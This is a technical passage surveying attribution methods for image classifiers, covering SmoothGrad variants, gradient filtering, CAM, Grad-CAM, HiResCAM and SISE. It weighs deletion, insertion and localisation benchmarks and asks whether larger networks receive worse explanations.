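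*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves that gradients amplify rapid changes in a network's response and that adding noise to the input dampens them. For example, suppose the score depends on a pixel's value t as sin t + 0.01 sin 1000t. The ripple is 1% as high as the main wave, but its slope reaches 10, while the main wave's slope never exceeds 1. Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ multiplies the slope of a wave with frequency ω by e^(−σ²ω²/2). With σ = 0.01, the ripple practically disappears and the main wave hardly changes. These frequencies describe how the score varies with a pixel's brightness, not how a pattern such as a checkerboard repeats across the image.

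The noise must be large enough to move copies of the image to where the gradient is different. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each linear region. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) tests a related averaging method with 100 copies and noise scales from 0.0001 to 2. Averaging was ineffective at scales of 0.001 and below, which the paper attributes to most copies staying in the same linear region as the original image.

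Bykov and colleagues found that the 10–20% noise recommended for SmoothGrad is large enough to push images across the decision boundary and significantly reduce accuracy. They hypothesise that SmoothGrad works partly by picking up strong gradients near that boundary, as well as by cancelling fluctuations. If so, its map partly describes how the network treats images that it would label differently from the original.

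Mehrpanah and colleagues object more generally that a smoothed map explains a smoothed substitute for the network. They use the term "explanation gap" for the difference in expected frequency between the two.

### Adapting the noise to each pixel

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, point out that SmoothGrad approaches a fixed limit as the number of copies grows:

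M̂(x) → ∫ M(x + ε) p(ε) dε

where p is the bell curve from which the noise comes. They still saw noise in maps close to this limit, and they blame impossible pixel values. Half the noisy copies of a black pixel, for instance, are darker than black. In 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a noise level of 20%, 12.6% of the pixel values fell outside the valid range. Taking more samples doesn't change this proportion.

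Their method, AdaptGrad, gives each pixel its own noise level, in proportion to its distance from the nearer end of the range:

σᵢ = min(xᵢ − x_min, x_max − xᵢ) / (√2 · erfinv((1 + c)/2))

The function erfinv is the inverse of the error function, which gives probabilities under a bell curve, and c is a chosen confidence level. At the recommended c = 0.95, the denominator is 2.24. On a scale from 0 to 1, a mid-grey pixel has a σ of 0.22 and a pixel at 0.05 has a σ of 0.022. A completely black or white pixel gets no noise. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that AdaptGrad may leave in more of the gradient's own fluctuations, because the nearer limit restricts the noise even when the pixel is far from the other limit.

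The evidence that AdaptGrad's maps are less noisy is mostly visual. The main measurement in its favour is sparseness, measured by the Gini coefficient, which on VGG-16 was 0.542 for the plain gradient, 0.533 for SmoothGrad and 0.561 for AdaptGrad. But the Gini coefficient can't detect speckle, and SmoothGrad even scores lower on it than the plain gradient.

### Averaging over noisy networks

NoiseGrad leaves the image alone and perturbs the network. It multiplies every weight by a random number close to 1, computes a map, and averages the maps of several such networks:

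M̂(x) = (1/m) Σ M(x; Wᵢ), with Wᵢ = W · ηᵢ and ηᵢ drawn from N(1, σ²)

NoiseGrad treats as noise anything that depends on the exact values of the weights. Bykov and colleagues recommend choosing the noise level σ so that accuracy, measured relative to chance, falls by about 5%. They found ten perturbed networks sufficient. Their FusionGrad method adds noise to both the image and the weights, each at half the usual level.

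They tested the methods on handwritten digits pasted onto unrelated photographs, so that only the digit could help with the label. The results are averages over 256 images for a small residual network:

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | NoiseGrad | FusionGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Faithfulness | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Maximum sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.076 | 0.059 | 0.022 | 0.015 |

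The clearest gain over SmoothGrad is in stability. Faithfulness hardly changed, and the differences are small next to its standard deviation of about 0.15.

The perturbed networks are all small variations of the original, so NoiseGrad shouldn't be expected to remove the differences between separately trained networks. Its map also reflects all of the perturbed networks, most of which are less accurate than the one in use.

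### Filtering out high frequencies

Muzellec and colleagues assume that the noise is the finest detail in the gradient. Their method, FORGrad, removes spatial frequencies above a cut-off from the gradient. For each combination of network and attribution method, they chose the cut-off that gave the best faithfulness (insertion score minus deletion score) on 1,280 images. They then tested each cut-off on 1,280 other images.

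| Faithfulness on ResNet-50 | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |

RISE scored 0.41 without filtering, but it took 626 seconds for 100 images, compared with less than one second for the filtered gradient. On a vision transformer, which has no max pooling, filtering raised the gradient's score only from 0.09 to 0.10. This small gain fits the idea that downsampling is a source of the high frequencies in convolutional networks.

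SmoothGrad gained more than the plain gradient, so averaging over noisy images evidently leaves much of the high-frequency content. That makes sense if the content comes from strides and pooling, because averaging can't remove a grid that appears in the same place in every copy.

Muzellec and colleagues tested whether the discarded frequencies carried information by using the gradient to predict how the network's output would respond to small changes in the image. The filtered gradient predicted this almost as well as the original, and better than shuffled or random gradients did. They conclude that the high frequencies are uninformative. This conclusion is safest for smooth changes, because high frequencies in the gradient have almost no effect on the predicted response to a smooth change, whether or not they are accurate.

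Their deletion results are also less favourable than the overall scores. In a repeat of the test that replaced removed pixels with random values, filtering improved the gradient's insertion score from 0.27 to 0.37 but slightly worsened its deletion score, from 0.08 to 0.09. Herdt and colleagues' trained replacement and backward fix also improved insertion but worsened deletion.

A flaw in the deletion test may explain at least part of this. Grabska-Barwińska notes that removing scattered pixels creates high-frequency patterns that tend to confuse a network wherever they fall. A control by Muzellec and colleagues supports this. A map of randomly scattered pixels had a deletion score of 0.138, almost as good as the real gradient's 0.127, while a randomly placed smooth blob scored 0.205. A speckled map can therefore score well on the deletion test without identifying the pixels that matter.

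## Whether larger networks get worse explanations

The ways in which size and depth add noise suggest a simple argument that larger networks are harder to explain:

1. Larger networks have more features.
2. More features make attributions noisier.
3. Noisier attributions are harder to use.

Within a family of networks, the first premise is true of activations. Excluding shortcuts, the convolutions in ResNet-18 output about 2.3 million activations for a 224 × 224 image, compared with 20.5 million in ResNet-152. The premise isn't true of pixels, because an attribution map of that image has 50,176 scores whichever network it explains. The argument therefore has to be that extra activations inside the network add noise to a fixed number of pixel scores.

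Having more activations does not by itself make a pixel attribution map noisier. Suppose every hidden channel is duplicated and its outgoing weights are halved. The network then has twice as many hidden activations, but each layer receives the same total inputs as before. Every image keeps its score and every pixel keeps its gradient, so the map is no noisier. (A list of channel attributions would have twice as many entries, each half as large.) If larger networks have noisier pixel maps, the cause must be what their extra channels and layers compute, and finding out requires measurements on trained networks.

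### Deletion and insertion tests

Many of these measurements use deletion and insertion tests, which remove or restore pixels, starting with the highest-ranked, and track the label's probability. The score is often the average probability over all steps, so a good map scores low on deletion and high on insertion. For example, a deletion test with probabilities of 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 scores 0.33, which is better than the 0.58 from probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.

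The main flaw is that a photograph full of holes looks unlike the images the network trained on. The network's confidence may fall because the picture is strange, even if the missing pixels didn't matter. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) divided ImageNet photographs into 16 square patches and removed from each the patch whose removal did the most damage. The accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 76% to 42%. After further training on images with missing patches, it fell only from 77% to 54%. About a third of the original drop therefore seems to have come from the images being unfamiliar.

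An earlier remedy, ROAR, retrains the network on images with their top-ranked pixels removed, so each attribution method is judged on a different network. The holes can also reveal the label, since deleting every pixel of a bird leaves a bird-shaped hole.

Deletion scores are also a poor way to compare networks of different sizes, because they depend on how confident each network is. Suppose two networks choose between two labels, and the second network's scores are always half the first's. When a test removes the evidence in two steps, the correct label's lead falls from 4 to 2 to 0 in the first network and from 2 to 1 to 0 in the second. Softmax turns these leads into probabilities of 0.98, 0.88 and 0.50 for the first and 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50 for the second. The averages are 0.79 and 0.70. A lower average counts as better, so the second network appears to have the better explanation, although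 both maps rank the pixels identically.

### Removing one patch at a time

Hesse and colleagues designed a score that avoids both problems. They first train each network further on ImageNet, with one random patch missing from half the images, so that the network is used to seeing both whole images and images with one hole. The position of the hole is random and reveals nothing about the label. The test then has four steps:

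1. Divide the image into 16 patches, each 56 × 56 pixels for a 224 × 224 image.
2. Remove one patch at a time and record how far the label's raw score drops.
3. Add up the attributions inside each patch.
4. Compare the ranking of the patches by attribution with their ranking by drop.

For the comparison they use Spearman's rank correlation, which without ties is

r = 1 − 6 Σ dₘ² / (P(P² − 1))

where P is the number of patches and dₘ is the difference between patch m's two ranks. With four patches, drops of 2.0, 0.5, 0.1 and −0.3 and attributions of 0.9, 0.2, 0.4 and −0.1, the two middle patches swap places. The sum of squares is 2 and r = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0 on average. Halving all of a network's outputs doesn't change r, so scores for different networks are comparable. The final figure is the average over all the images in ImageNet's evaluation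 set.

The table compares this score with a gradual deletion test on ResNet-50. Higher is better in both columns.

| Method | One patch at a time | Gradual deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, random-pixel baseline | 0.255 | 0.198 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 0.537 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.196 | 0.162 |
| RISE | 0.131 | 0.480 |
| Gradient (absolute value) | 0.127 | 0.196 |
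| Gradient × input | 0.070 | 0.124 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.049 | 0.224 |
| Gradient × input with SmoothGrad | −0.005 | 0.188 |

Even the best of these scores is low. If 16 patches were ranked at random, r would have a standard deviation of 1/√15, or 0.26, so about one ranking in six would reach 0.25 on any given image. The average over thousands of images is clearly better than chance, but a single map is weak evidence about which patch mattered most.

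SmoothGrad makes maps look cleaner, but it lowered the score of every method that Hesse and colleagues combined it with. This is a problem for the third premise, at least if "noisier" means speckled, because a smoother map can be less accurate. The scores may have fallen because SmoothGrad uses noisy copies of the image, which the further training did not prepare the network for. In the gradual deletion test, SmoothGrad improved both gradient × input and integrated gradients, so using only that test would have led to the opposite conclusion.

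The test's score can't detect speckle within a patch, because adding up the attributions of 3,136 pixels cancels much of the independent noise between them.

Two networks designed to be explainable scored better than any explanation method did on the ordinary ResNet-50. B-cos ResNet-50, whose layers respond strongly only when their weights align with their input, scored 0.314. BagNet-33 scored 0.797. It evaluates pieces of the image 33 pixels wide and averages the results, so removing a patch mostly removes that patch's own contribution. The test suits this design almost perfectly, because the test also treats each patch as acting alone. An ordinary network combines evidence from distant regions, which one number per patch can't fully describe. BagNet-33 is also less accurate than ResNet-50, at 68% compared with 77%.

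### Deeper and wider networks score lower

Hesse and colleagues found that attribution scores fell as depth increased from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152. Scores also fell with depth in VGG networks. Almost all methods scored lower on a wide ResNet-50 than on the standard one. Across all the networks tested, more accurate ones tended to have lower attribution scores, and accuracy gained from extra depth came with a larger drop than accuracy gained from extra width.

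This is the strongest evidence that larger networks get worse explanations, but it doesn't show that the number of features is the cause. VGG-16 has more activations than ResNet-50 (13.5 million against 9.1 million), yet the attribution methods scored higher on VGG-16. Removing batch normalisation from ResNet-50 improved the score of every method tested, even though the network kept all its convolutional channels. This improvement also doesn't fit the theory of shattered gradients, because Balduzzi and colleagues calculated that batch normalisation makes the gradients of residual networks more stable.

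Another possible cause is that larger networks cope better with a missing patch. After the further training, removing the most damaging patch lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 27 percentage points but ResNet-152's by only 21. If the drops in output are smaller and closer together, they are harder to rank, even with a noise-free map. This can't explain every difference between designs, because BagNet-33 lost only 13 points and still had by far the highest score.

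Hesse and colleagues repeated the further training of ResNet-50 with five random seeds and got nearly identical scores. But all five runs started from the same trained network, so this doesn't show how much the scores would vary if the network were trained from scratch each time.

### Whether the maps fall on the right region

In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) compared maps with regions that people had marked as relevant. They used chest X-rays of patients with COVID-19, photographs of cats and dogs, and chest X-rays showing a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). Their 11 models were ResNets, DenseNets and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They explained each model with the gradient, integrated gradients, GradientSHAP (an approximation of Shapley values),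 Grad-CAM and feature permutation, which swaps 16 × 16 patches between images.

Their first score, relevance rank accuracy, takes as many top-ranked pixels as there are pixels in the marked region (the mask), and gives the share that fall inside it:

RRA = |top K pixels ∩ mask| / K, where K is the number of pixels in the mask

A random map would on average score the mask's share of the image, which is the chance level in this table:

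| | Chance | Integrated gradients, ResNet-18 | Integrated gradients, ResNet-101 | Grad-CAM, ResNet-18 | Grad-CAM, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.181 | 0.228 | 0.226 | 0.258 | 0.253 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.297 | 0.347 | 0.348 | 0.368 | 0.411 |
| Pneumothorax X-rays | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.023 | 0.014 | 0.013 |

ResNet-101 has about four times as many parameters as ResNet-18, but the only sizeable difference between their scores is for Grad-CAM on the pets. Most of the scores are also close to chance, which leaves little room for them to get worse, so the test could miss real differences between network sizes.

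The second score, dual-polarity precision, averages the share of positive attribution that falls inside the mask and the share of negative attribution that falls outside it. A random map with both signs scores 0.5, and the gradient, integrated gradients and GradientSHAP all scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on every dataset. Grad-CAM has no negative attributions, so its maximum is 0.5. Cedro and Chlebus take Grad-CAM's baseline to be 0, but a random positive map would score half the share of the image that the mask covers, or about 0.15 for the pets. Grad-CAM's scores there, 0.16 to 0.23, are therefore only about 0.01 to 0.08 above chance.

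To test the effect of size, they compared the models within each family, for every dataset, method and score. This gave 90 comparisons:

| Result | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| No significant difference between sizes | 48 |
| Significant, with the largest model best | 11 |
| Significant, with a smaller model equal or better | 31 |

The last two rows are roughly consistent with size making no difference. Most comparisons had three or four models, so the largest would come first in a quarter to a third of them by chance, and it came first in 11 of the 42 significant results. The differences were also mostly negligible to small. On the COVID-19 X-rays, for instance, the integrated gradients scores differed significantly between the ResNets, but they were 0.228, 0.235, 0.214 and 0.226 in order of increasing depth.

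The tests treated each model's 600 explanations as separate observations, although they came from only three training runs. The tests can therefore detect tiny differences between these particular networks that might not recur in newly trained ones.

Human masks are also an imperfect standard, because they mark where people expect the evidence to be, while an attribution map should show what the network used. Most of the networks classified the pneumothorax X-rays fairly well, with an AUC between 0.80 and 0.87 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), yet their maps almost entirely missed the marked areas. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may have relied on imaging artefacts or other cues outside the mask. If so, an accurate map would score worse than a misleading one that highlighted the lung injury. The masks also cover just 1.4% of the image on average, so a small shift in the map is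 enough to ruin its score.

### Results that favour larger networks

Yang and Wang (2024), in *Language Model as Visual Explainer*, report that larger networks get better explanations. Their method, LVX, uses a language model to list the visual attributes of each label in a tree, such as "fins" under "white shark", and collects example images for each attribute. To explain a new image, it finds the examples whose feature vectors are closest to the image's and returns their attributes. The main score, which goes up to 100, measures the overlap between these attributes and a tree that people have checked. As a control, Yang and Wang picked five attributes at random from the predicted label's tree.

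| Overlap on ImageNet | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LVX | 23.87 | 25.09 | 25.99 | 26.51 |
| Random attributes | 22.52 | 23.74 | 24.59 | 24.94 |
| Difference | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.40 | 1.57 |

LVX gained 2.64 points from the smallest network to the largest, but the random attributes gained 2.42, probably because a more accurate network picks the right label more often and so starts from the right tree. Only the remaining 0.22 points may reflect better explanations. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 scored higher than both ResNet-18 and ResNet-50.

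LVX also returns a few attributes no matter how many activations the network has, so it avoids the problem raised in the argument. Its results are compatible with pixel maps getting noisier as networks grow.

*Attribute-formed Class-specific Concept Space* (2025) is an even clearer case of using a different measure. It recommends larger versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, for "interpretable image recognition" because classifiers that used them to score images against written attributes were more accurate. This shows that larger models recognise the attributes better, not that their decisions are easier to explain.

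Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, varied depth and width within a single design. They started with six layers of 48 channels each and trained the network on CIFAR-10 with penalties for using layers and channels. The strongest penalties left about two layers or seven channels per layer. To make a map, they disturbed a 5 × 5 window at every position and recorded the drop in the correct label's probability.

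The heavily restricted networks had attributions spread across the whole image, while those of the larger networks were concentrated on parts such as a dog's face. But the restricted networks were also much less accurate. Among networks of similar accuracy, the shallower ones had only slightly more diffuse attributions. Butkus and colleagues leave a more controlled test to future work.

A map can be diffuse without being noisy. They measured spread with entropy, which can't detect speckle, and a shallow network may use evidence from all over the image. They also made each map non-negative by shifting all its values before calculating the entropy. One strongly negative pixel therefore raises all the others and makes the map look more diffuse.

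### Whether people find larger networks easier to understand

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested individual units, which are channels in a convolutional network. Larger networks might be expected to have channels with clearer meanings, because a network with more channels has less need to pack several patterns into one.

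Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and images that activated it weakly, then judged which of two new images activated it more. They gave more than 130,000 responses covering 767 units in nine models, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million.

People chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model when the examples were real photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither larger models nor larger training sets improved accuracy. ConvNeXt-B and a vision transformer scored below GoogLeNet, the oldest model, although most differences between models were not significant. Scores dropped sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues made the two new images less extreme, so 80% overstates how well people understood the units.

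Part of the comparison depended on the task. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated it for two of the models but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the activation range. These images give little information about the unit, so people should have been guessing, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the transformer ViT-B/32. They could apparently rule out one image by learning what the unit did not respond to. ResNet-50 had scored higher in the original experiment, at 83% against 80% for ViT-B/32, but the order reverses when these new baselines are subtracted, with ViT-B/32 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 23 points above.

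Colin and colleagues therefore used a different task, in which participants clicked where they expected a feature to appear in a new image. The features were concept directions instead of single units. Chance was 50 on their scale. The larger of two ordinary transformers, ViT-B, scored 86, and the smaller ViT-S, which has half as many channels, scored 80.3. This result favours the larger model, but it is only one pair. Four models about as large as ViT-B but trained differently scored between 71 and 79.7, so training made more difference than size did.

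Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. They were most confident when describing the features of DINOv2, the model with the lowest clicking score. An explanation that seems clear can still be misleading, which is another reason not to judge attribution maps by how clean they look. None of these experiments directly tests the third premise. A direct test would compare how well people predict the same network's behaviour from noisier and cleaner maps.

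### No study changes only the number of features

Some of these results are compatible because the studies measure different aspects of explanation quality. Hesse and colleagues measure how well a map predicts the network's reaction to a missing patch, while Cedro and Chlebus measure how well it matches human expectations. If a deeper network relies more on the lungs and less on imaging artefacts, its maps could score higher on localisation and lower on faithfulness. Woerl and colleagues found that adding channels made the maps of separately trained networks more alike, whereas Hesse and colleagues found less accurate maps in the wider ResNet-50. These findings are also compatible, since maps from different networks can be similar without accurately explaining those networks.

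The studies also change several things at once. ResNet-152 differs from ResNet-18 in depth, number of channels, type of block and accuracy, as well as in number of activations. Butkus and colleagues kept the basic design fixed, but their penalties also changed the weights and the accuracy. Hesse and colleagues, and Cedro and Chlebus, compared networks at a fixed image size, so the number of pixel attributions stayed the same across networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged the same pictures but measured gradients, not the quality of explanations.

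The closest thing to a direct test is a check Hesse and colleagues ran on their own score. They divided the images into 4, 16 or 64 patches, which changes the number of features to be ranked in each map but not the design of the network. The scores fell as the number of patches rose, and with 64 patches most methods scored between 0 and 0.06. A random ranking scores 0 on average for any number of patches, so a change in the chance level can't explain the fall.

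Noise in the attributions is a plausible cause, because averaging over a patch of 28 × 28 pixels removes less of it than averaging over 56 × 56 pixels. But removing a smaller patch also changes the output less, and the network can more easily compensate using neighbouring patches, so the drops in output are harder to rank. Finer explanations are therefore less accurate by this measure, but the check doesn't show how much of this is due to noise and how much to the smaller effect of each feature.

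## Pooling positions and grouping pixels

If small features are hard to score accurately, an attribution method can score larger ones instead. It can add up the channels at each position of a coarse layer in the network, or treat a group of pixels in the image as one feature. Both approaches produce fewer scores but lose detail.

### From an average to a map

Class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, relies on the fact that global average pooling and the final linear layer are both sums. Let Aₖ(i, j) be the activation of channel k at position (i, j) in the last convolutional layer, Z the number of positions, and wₖ the channel's weight for a label. Leaving out the constant term, the label's score is

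S = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j) = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j)

The second expression adds the same products in a different order. Its inner sum is one number per position, and these numbers form the map:

M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j)

The score is the average of the map. In the stripe network, channel A has two rows of 3, 0 and a weight of 2, and channel B has two rows of 0, 3 and a weight of 1. The map therefore has two rows of 6, 3, and their average is 4.5, which is the network's score. Pooling removes the positions of the activations before the classifier, but the map still shows them because it is computed from the layer before the pooling.

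CAM needs a network in which only global average pooling and one linear layer follow the convolutions. Zhou and colleagues had to rebuild and retrain networks that didn't have this structure, which raised the classification error of a VGG network from 31.2% to 33.4% and that of AlexNet from 42.6% to 51.1%. They also removed some late layers to get finer maps. The rebuilt GoogLeNet had a 14 × 14 map instead of a 7 × 7 one, and its error in drawing a box around the object was 43.0%, down from 49.3%, although it classified images slightly less accurately. They attribute the original network's poor boxes to its coarse map, but the rebuilt network also had an extra convolutional layer.

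### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided the retraining by replacing the classifier's weight with an average gradient:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

L(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

In a network with global average pooling, the gradient is wₖ/Z at every position, so Grad-CAM gives the CAM map divided by Z, with negative values set to zero. In the stripe network, the channel weights are 0.5 and 0.25, and the map has two rows of 1.5, 0.75. The map values are the gradient × input attributions of the pooled layer, summed over the channels.

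For ResNet-50 and a 224 × 224 image, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The last convolutional stage outputs 2,048 channels of 7 × 7, or 100,352 activations, and the backward pass gives each one a gradient.
2. Averaging the gradients over the 49 positions leaves 2,048 channel weights.
3. Multiplying each channel by its weight and adding up the channels leaves a map of 49 cells.
4. The ReLU removes the negative cells.
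5. Bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values in proportion to distance, enlarges the map to the size of the image. Each cell stretches over 32 × 32 pixels.

The map has 50,176 pixels but only 49 independent values. A 448 × 448 image would still have 2,048 channel weights, but 196 cells instead of 49. Summing over the channels divides the number of features by 2,048, but that number still grows with the size of the image.

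On VGG-16, Grad-CAM got the object's label or box wrong on 56.5% of images, compared with 57.2% for CAM. CAM's retrained network mislabelled more images, but when the label was correct, its boxes were right about 64% of the time, compared with about 62% for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's lower overall error therefore comes from keeping the original classifier.

### Why the maps look clean

A Grad-CAM map would look smooth even if its 49 values were random, because interpolation makes neighbouring pixels nearly equal. The speckle filter that Myana and colleagues use would return exactly zero at more than 99% of the positions in such a map, because the enlarged map bends only at the cell centres.

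Removing negative values with a ReLU cleans the map further. If one cell adds 6 to the score and another subtracts 4, their values become 6 and 0. The map then no longer shows the evidence against the label, and its total is 6 instead of 2. Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values because they probably belong to other objects in the image, and found that localisation was worse without this step. Software usually also rescales each map so that its highest value is 1, which makes a map of weak evidence look as bright as a map of strong evidence.

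None of these steps checks whether the 49 values are right, so a clean map isn't evidence of a faithful one.

### One weight for a whole channel

Averaging the gradient also assumes that a channel matters equally everywhere. This is true if global average pooling follows the layer, but a fully connected layer can give a channel a large weight in one part of the image and zero weight in another. Suppose a single channel has two cells, both with an activation of 3, and the score is twice the left cell's activation. The gradients are 2 and 0, and their average is 1. Grad-CAM therefore gives both cells a value of 3, although the right one has no effect on the score.

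Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, leave out the averaging:

H(i, j) = Σₖ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j)

This gives the two cells 6 and 0. If only one linear layer follows the last convolutional layer, H shows exactly how much each position adds to the score. For networks with global average pooling, including standard ResNets and DenseNets, CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map at the last convolutional layer, apart from scale, before negative values are removed.

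To see how much the averaging matters in a trained network, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) modified VGG-16 in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. They permanently set to zero all the weights that connect the lower 9 of 14 rows of the last convolutional layer to the classifier, so the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows can't influence the output. The network still reached 66.5% accuracy, compared with 71.5% without this change.

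They then made 100 images with one animal above the wall and another of the same kind below it, and measured how much of each map fell in the unseen strip. Besides Grad-CAM, they tested several variants that differ mainly in how they weight the channels. One of them, *Grad-CAM++* (2017), uses only positive gradients and is meant to help when an image contains several instances of an object. The measure is the square root of the summed squares inside the strip, divided by the same quantity for the whole map:

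| Method | What determines a channel's weight | Strength in the unseen strip |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7% |
| Grad-CAM++ | Positive gradients, adjusted by higher derivatives | 28.8% |
| XGradCAM | Average gradient, counting strong activations more | 23.8% |
| Score-CAM | Output when the channel's map masks the image | 19.9% |
| Ablation-CAM | Drop in the score when the channel is set to zero | 21.0% |
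| Opti-CAM | A search for the weights whose combined map works best as a mask | 32.7% |
| HiResCAM | A separate gradient at every position | 0.0% |

A uniform map would score 49%, so most of these methods favoured the visible part. But any score above zero is misplaced credit, and changing how a method calculates the channel weight didn't remove it. Only HiResCAM, which has no single weight per channel, gave the strip no credit.

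People may well prefer the less accurate of two maps. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps side by side for 250 image-label pairs, using a ResNet-34 without global average pooling. For most labels, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's highlights bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM also overlapped the objects slightly more, at 31.8% versus 29.1% for HiResCAM. But HiResCAM shows exactly what the last layer of this network added up, so Grad-CAM's apparent advantages came from its differences from that sum.

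### A cell sees more than its square

HiResCAM has a different fault in the network with the wall. Its enlarged map is blank over the lower 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% has no influence on the classifier. The classifier uses the top five rows of cells, which the map draws over the top 80 rows of pixels, but those cells depend on the top 170 rows of pixels through their receptive fields.

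The width of a receptive field follows from the filter widths k and strides s of the layers:

r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) · s₁ · s₂ · … · sₗ₋₁

For the stripe network, this gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 pixels. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* lists receptive fields of 212 pixels for VGG-16, 483 for ResNet-50 and 1,027 for ResNet-101, all with cells 32 pixels apart. Each of the 49 cells in ResNet-50 can therefore respond to the entire 224 × 224 image, but each cell appears on the map as a square covering 2% of the image.

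These widths are upper bounds, but even the region of real influence grows faster than the square. *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) measured the region's radius in ResNet-50 on 5,000 photographs. From one stage to the next, the radius grew by a factor of 2.29 on average, while the spacing of the cells doubled. Over three steps, the radius therefore grows 12-fold and the spacing 8-fold.

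In *FAME* (Feature Activation Map Explanation), Zhang and Günther (2026) studied which pixels individual cells respond to. They changed the image in small steps to push all of a cell's activations towards zero, then recorded how much each pixel had changed. In ResNet-101, some cells of a bear photograph depended on a local part such as an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background. In a relatively shallow face-recognition network, the cells mostly responded to the area beneath them. In two deeper ones, cells at the top of the map responded to the centre of the face.

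This evidence consists of example images, with no measured width or average over many photographs. It shows that a cell's square can be the wrong place to look, but not how often this happens or how far off the square is.

To explain a label, FAME takes up to 500 small steps that change the label's score, and uses the size of each pixel's total change as its attribution. Zhang and Günther compared it with other methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, using a deletion test in which a higher number means a faster loss of performance:

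| | Grad-CAM | FullGrad-CAM | FAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% of pixels removed | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Top 30% removed | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.15 |
| Top 50% removed | 2.26 | 2.29 | 2.17 |
| Overlap with the object's box | 39% | 49% | 46% |

FAME was clearly better at finding the first few pixels that matter, but slightly worse once half the image had been removed. The test also suits FAME, which looks for the pixels whose alteration changes the score most.

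FAME doesn't assign cells to squares, but its pixel-level maps are still noisy, so it blurs them with a standard deviation of 7.7 pixels before displaying them. For independent noise, this smooths about as much as averaging 745 pixels, which is not far below the 1,024 pixels in one of ResNet-50's cells. The finished map is therefore less detailed than its pixel-level calculation suggests.

### Recovering detail from earlier layers

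Earlier layers have more positions, so they can show finer detail, but their channels are less specific to a label. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM became much worse at distinguishing labels at earlier layers. Their remedy, Guided Grad-CAM, multiplies the enlarged map by a detailed pixel map from guided backpropagation, a modified gradient that also blocks negative values at each ReLU. Draelos and Carin cite findings that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the image, and that Guided Grad-CAM looks convincing even when the network's weights are random. The added detail may therefore come from the image instead of the network's decision.

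SISE (Semantic Input Sampling for Explanation) uses the earlier layers but tests what their channels highlight. Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks through Attribution-Based Input Sampling and Block-Wise Feature Aggregation*. It has four steps:

1. Take the channels from the last layer of each convolutional block. Information can bypass other layers through shortcuts, but it has to pass through the points where the network shrinks its maps. In ResNet-50 this gives 64 + 256 + 512 + 1,024 + 2,048 = 3,904 channels.
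2. Keep only the channels whose average gradient for the label is positive, about 1,900 of them. Enlarge each one to the size of the image and rescale it to run from 0 to 1.
3. Run RISE with the enlarged channels as masks instead of random ones, which gives one map for each block. SISE also divides each mask by its total, so that a mask can't earn credit for the background just by revealing most of the image.
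4. Combine the blocks' maps from early to late. At each stage, add two maps and delete whatever lies outside the bright area of the later one.

Sattarzadeh and colleagues tested SISE on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of photographs that often contain several objects. These are the results for ResNet-50:

| | SISE | Grad-CAM | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the map inside the object | 66.1% | 60.1% | 32.9% |
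| Overlap of the top 20% of pixels with the object | 31.4% | 32.2% | 27.4% |
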